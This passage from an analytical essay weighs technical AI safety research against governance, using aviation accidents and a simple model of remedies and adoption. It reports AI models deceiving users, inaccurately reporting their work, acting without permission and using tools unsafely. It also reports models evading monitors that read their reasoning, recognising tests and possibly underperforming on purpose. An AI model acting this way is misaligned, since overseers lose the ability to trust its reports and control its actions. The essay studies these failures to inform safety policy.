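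Downer suggests that normal accidents are most likely in complex, tightly coupled systems, whereas epistemic accidents are most likely in highly innovative ones, where engineers have less experience to draw on. Epistemic accidents are also more likely to happen again. The exact sequence at Three Mile Island might never recur, but another 737 of the same design and a similar age would probably have torn open soon afterwards. Likewise, an AI developer that sells one model to thousands of customers gives all of them the same undiscovered faults.

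### Whether patience would reveal the danger

A defender of premise 4 can reply that ignorance is partly a result of haste. Developers with better incentives would test for longer, and a regulator could make all of them wait until they understood their systems. Civil aviation partly supports this reply. Downer attributes much of aviation's safety to conservative design, such as manufacturers' slow adoption of composite materials, which let them keep using decades of knowledge about aluminium. The head of the FAA told Congress in 1980 that understanding aircraft takes 50, 60 or 70 years.

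The benefit of longer testing depends on how often a fault causes a failure. Suppose a fault in the power-grid agent causes an average of one power cut per 100 years of operation. If the firm tests ten copies for two months, it has less than a 2% chance of seeing a power cut. Testing them for a year raises this to about 10%. If 500 cities then buy the agent, they can expect about five power cuts a year in total.

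The firm could instead sell the agent to only ten cities for the first five years. The fault would then have a 39% chance of appearing in that time, and if it did, the firm could repair it before hundreds of other cities bought the agent. But those other cities would go without a useful product for five years, and the fault would still be more likely than not to stay hidden.

This calculation assumes that the tests include whatever triggers the fault. Boeing could have pressurised its fuselage another 150,000 times and probably still not learned about the effects of salt water. Airlines and investigators also learned a great deal from accidents. In 1954 two de Havilland Comets, among the earliest jet airliners, broke apart within four months of each other because stress had built up at the corners of their square windows. Investigators could not identify the cause after the first crash because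 the wreckage was in the sea. After the second, the authorities halted flights, recovered the wreckage and found the cause.

Finding the fault took patience, but somebody also had to recover the wreckage and work out what had happened to the metal. This is a good argument for governance that gives researchers time, evidence and money, but a poor one for ranking their work below governance, because the extra time would achieve little without researchers to use it. Learning from accidents is also much less acceptable if the first one could be a catastrophe.

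### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it had shelved the model after internal tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always accurately disclose what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it carried on with tasks without asking permission and used external tools when this was unsafe.

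These faults seem to have come partly from OpenAI's success in making the model less likely to give up on difficult tasks. That persistence also made it harder to keep the model within the limits users had set, which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described as a trade-off. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than an older model at staying within its authorised scope, so progress on this problem did not carry over reliably to the next version.

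The decision shows that a developer with adequate incentives can prevent accidents even before it has a fix. OpenAI could not yet make the model reliable enough, but its tests had revealed the danger and it could decline to sell the model. In that respect, the case supports premise 4. This kind of prevention also required somebody to build tests that could detect deception, and customers to wait until engineers improved the product.

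OpenAI's decision to scrap the GPT-6.1 Astra launch is weaker evidence about how developers usually behave. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls it a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds, and notes that it followed months of scrutiny. The model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the published reports don't identify. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold back, since businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then gives a false account of its work.

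The delay lasted seven weeks. On 17 November, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes OpenAI as being in a heated battle with Anthropic, which was days away from its stock market debut.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's main findings. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Honest reporting was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved, had fallen short. OpenAI compared the new model with GPT-6 Astra, not GPT-6.1 Astra, so these findings don't show how much it had fixed in seven weeks. They do suggest that OpenAI released the new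 model without fully solving the problem.

### What a rule needs from engineers

Even if governance came first, it would depend on technical knowledge. Suppose lawmakers want to prevent power cuts like the one in the power-grid example. They need three things from engineers:

- **A standard.** "Agents must be safe" gives a firm little guidance. "No agent may send more current through a line than the line can carry in its present condition" is much clearer, but somebody has to know how maintenance affects that limit.
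- **A test.** Inspectors need a way to find out whether an agent meets the standard, for example by running it on a simulated grid with damaged lines.
- **A way to detect breaches.** A firm might change the agent after the inspection, so the authorities need reliable records of which version is running and what it does.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe called the last of these "technical means to monitor those lines". Without such means, the authorities can't tell whom to punish.

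GPT-6.2 Astra shows how weak tests can limit a rule. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a company policy that works like a rule, sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as High and Critical. OpenAI strengthens its safeguards when it judges that a model has crossed a threshold, so it has to measure those abilities. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

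The biology results were hard to interpret. OpenAI's own tests showed little progress since GPT-6 Astra, and the company placed the new model at the High level. Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements, while another, SecureBio, found a mixture of gains and losses. Mowshowitz suspects that the model detected the testing and performed below its ability, though different tests could also produce different results for ordinary reasons. If he is right, a model could test below a threshold that its actual abilities exceed.

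Making such a policy binding on every developer would not remove this weakness. Suppose ten of the next 100 models are dangerous, and a law forbids releasing any model that fails a certain test. If the test detects 90% of dangerous models, one gets through. If models learn to recognise the test and it detects only half of the dangerous ones, five get through, even though every developer obeys the law.

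Simpler rules need less knowledge. A ban on AI agents in power grids requires only a way to recognise such agents, and a limit on how fast developers may advance, like the one in Gan's model, doesn't require testing whether each system is safe. But a simple rule also forbids harmless systems, which sacrifices their benefits and probably makes the rule harder to agree on. Better tests let lawmakers replace a broad ban with a narrower one.

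### The incentives of regulators and states

Regulators work under pressure, as engineers do, but the case for putting governance first often compares engineers under pressure with a regulator that does its job well. Besides the lack of resources and competence that Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention, regulators have incentives that can mislead them. An official who approves a dangerous agent may lose their job, while one who delays a safe agent will probably hear few complaints from the people it would have helped. But a minister who wants a company to build its offices in the region may press the same official to approve everything quickly.

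States have a further conflict of interest when they want the technology for themselves. A government may adopt accident-prone autonomous weapons because its adversaries have gained an advantage from them, as Bob Work expected the United States to do. It would then be writing safety rules for weapons it is in a hurry to buy.

Structural causes can explain failures of governance as well as engineering. The article on Fukushima says that many major disasters have involved failed regulation and ignored warnings. So a fair comparison of technical safety and governance has to use the tests engineers will probably produce and the laws governments will probably pass and enforce, including the faults of both.

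A regulator doesn't need perfect incentives to be useful. It may be enough for its incentives to differ from the developer's. The NTSB, for example, does not sell flights or self-driving cars, so it has little reason to hide the cause of a crash. Its investigators could criticise Uber, Arizona and the federal government in the same report.

### Remedies and adoption in one calculation

A simple calculation relates premise 4 to the claim on effort and money. Let k be the share of dangerous faults with a known remedy, and a the share of those remedies that developers adopt. If a does not depend on how many remedies exist, developers prevent a share k × a of the faults.

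Premises 1 and 2 amount to the claim that a is low. Premise 4 amounts to the claim that k is close to 1, because k is the share of faults that developers would prevent if perfect incentives raised a to 1. If k is only 0.2, 80% of the faults would remain even then.

| Starting point | Share prevented | Gain from adding 0.1 to k | Gain from adding 0.1 to a |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.2, a = 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
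| k = 0.9, a = 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

Research achieves more when developers are keen to use remedies but have few of them, while better incentives achieve more when developers have many remedies but use few. The better investment also depends on what each improvement costs. If k is 0.2 and a is 0.9, research is the better investment unless adding 0.1 to k costs more than 4.5 times as much as adding 0.1 to a.

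The right values for AI probably depend on the kind of accident. The value of k seems to have been high for the break-ins of summer 2026, because OpenAI and Anthropic could name monitoring and isolation measures that would have caught or prevented most of them. It seems to be much lower for models that recognise tests or misreport their work, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with both problems.

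The calculation leaves out the option of withholding a system that the developer cannot yet repair, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Of the faults that have no remedy, let d be the share that developers detect before release. If developers are as willing to withhold a system as to adopt a remedy, the share of faults they prevent is a × (k + (1 − k) × d). With k at 0.2, a at 0.9 and d at 0.5, this comes to 54%, three times the earlier figure.

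Adding 0.1 to d (better tests) now prevents another 7.2% of the faults, adding 0.1 to a (better incentives) prevents 6%, and adding 0.1 to k (new remedies) prevents 4.5%. Better incentives now prevent more faults than new remedies, even though remedies are scarce, because incentives also persuade developers to wait. But the assumption about willingness is generous, since withholding a product usually costs a developer much more than adding a safeguard to it.

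Treating k and a as independent is also unrealistic, because research can make a remedy cheap enough that more developers adopt it. Suppose a research programme raises k from 0.9 to 1 and the lower cost raises a from 0.2 to 0.3. The share of faults prevented then rises from 18% to 30%. With the gain in k alone, it would have risen only to 20%.

Governance can increase k in a similar way. With k at 0.2 and a at 0.9, a law that makes every developer adopt known remedies achieves little at first. But if the law also makes developers pay for accidents, they may fund research that raises k to 0.3. The share of accidents prevented would then be 30% instead of 20%.

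The two can also work against each other. Risk compensation could make developers less careful as remedies improve. If k rises from 0.2 to 0.3 while a falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the share prevented stays at 18%. A badly designed law could reduce k, for example by punishing companies so heavily for reporting near misses that they hide them and nobody else can learn from them.

Changes in the technology also affect k. When aircraft makers replace aluminium with a new material, some of what they learned from past failures no longer applies. An AI developer that replaces its model every few months may lose knowledge in the same way, so k can fall even while researchers are making discoveries. A rule that slowed these replacements would give researchers more time to study each model, which could raise k even if developers were no more willing to adopt the findings.
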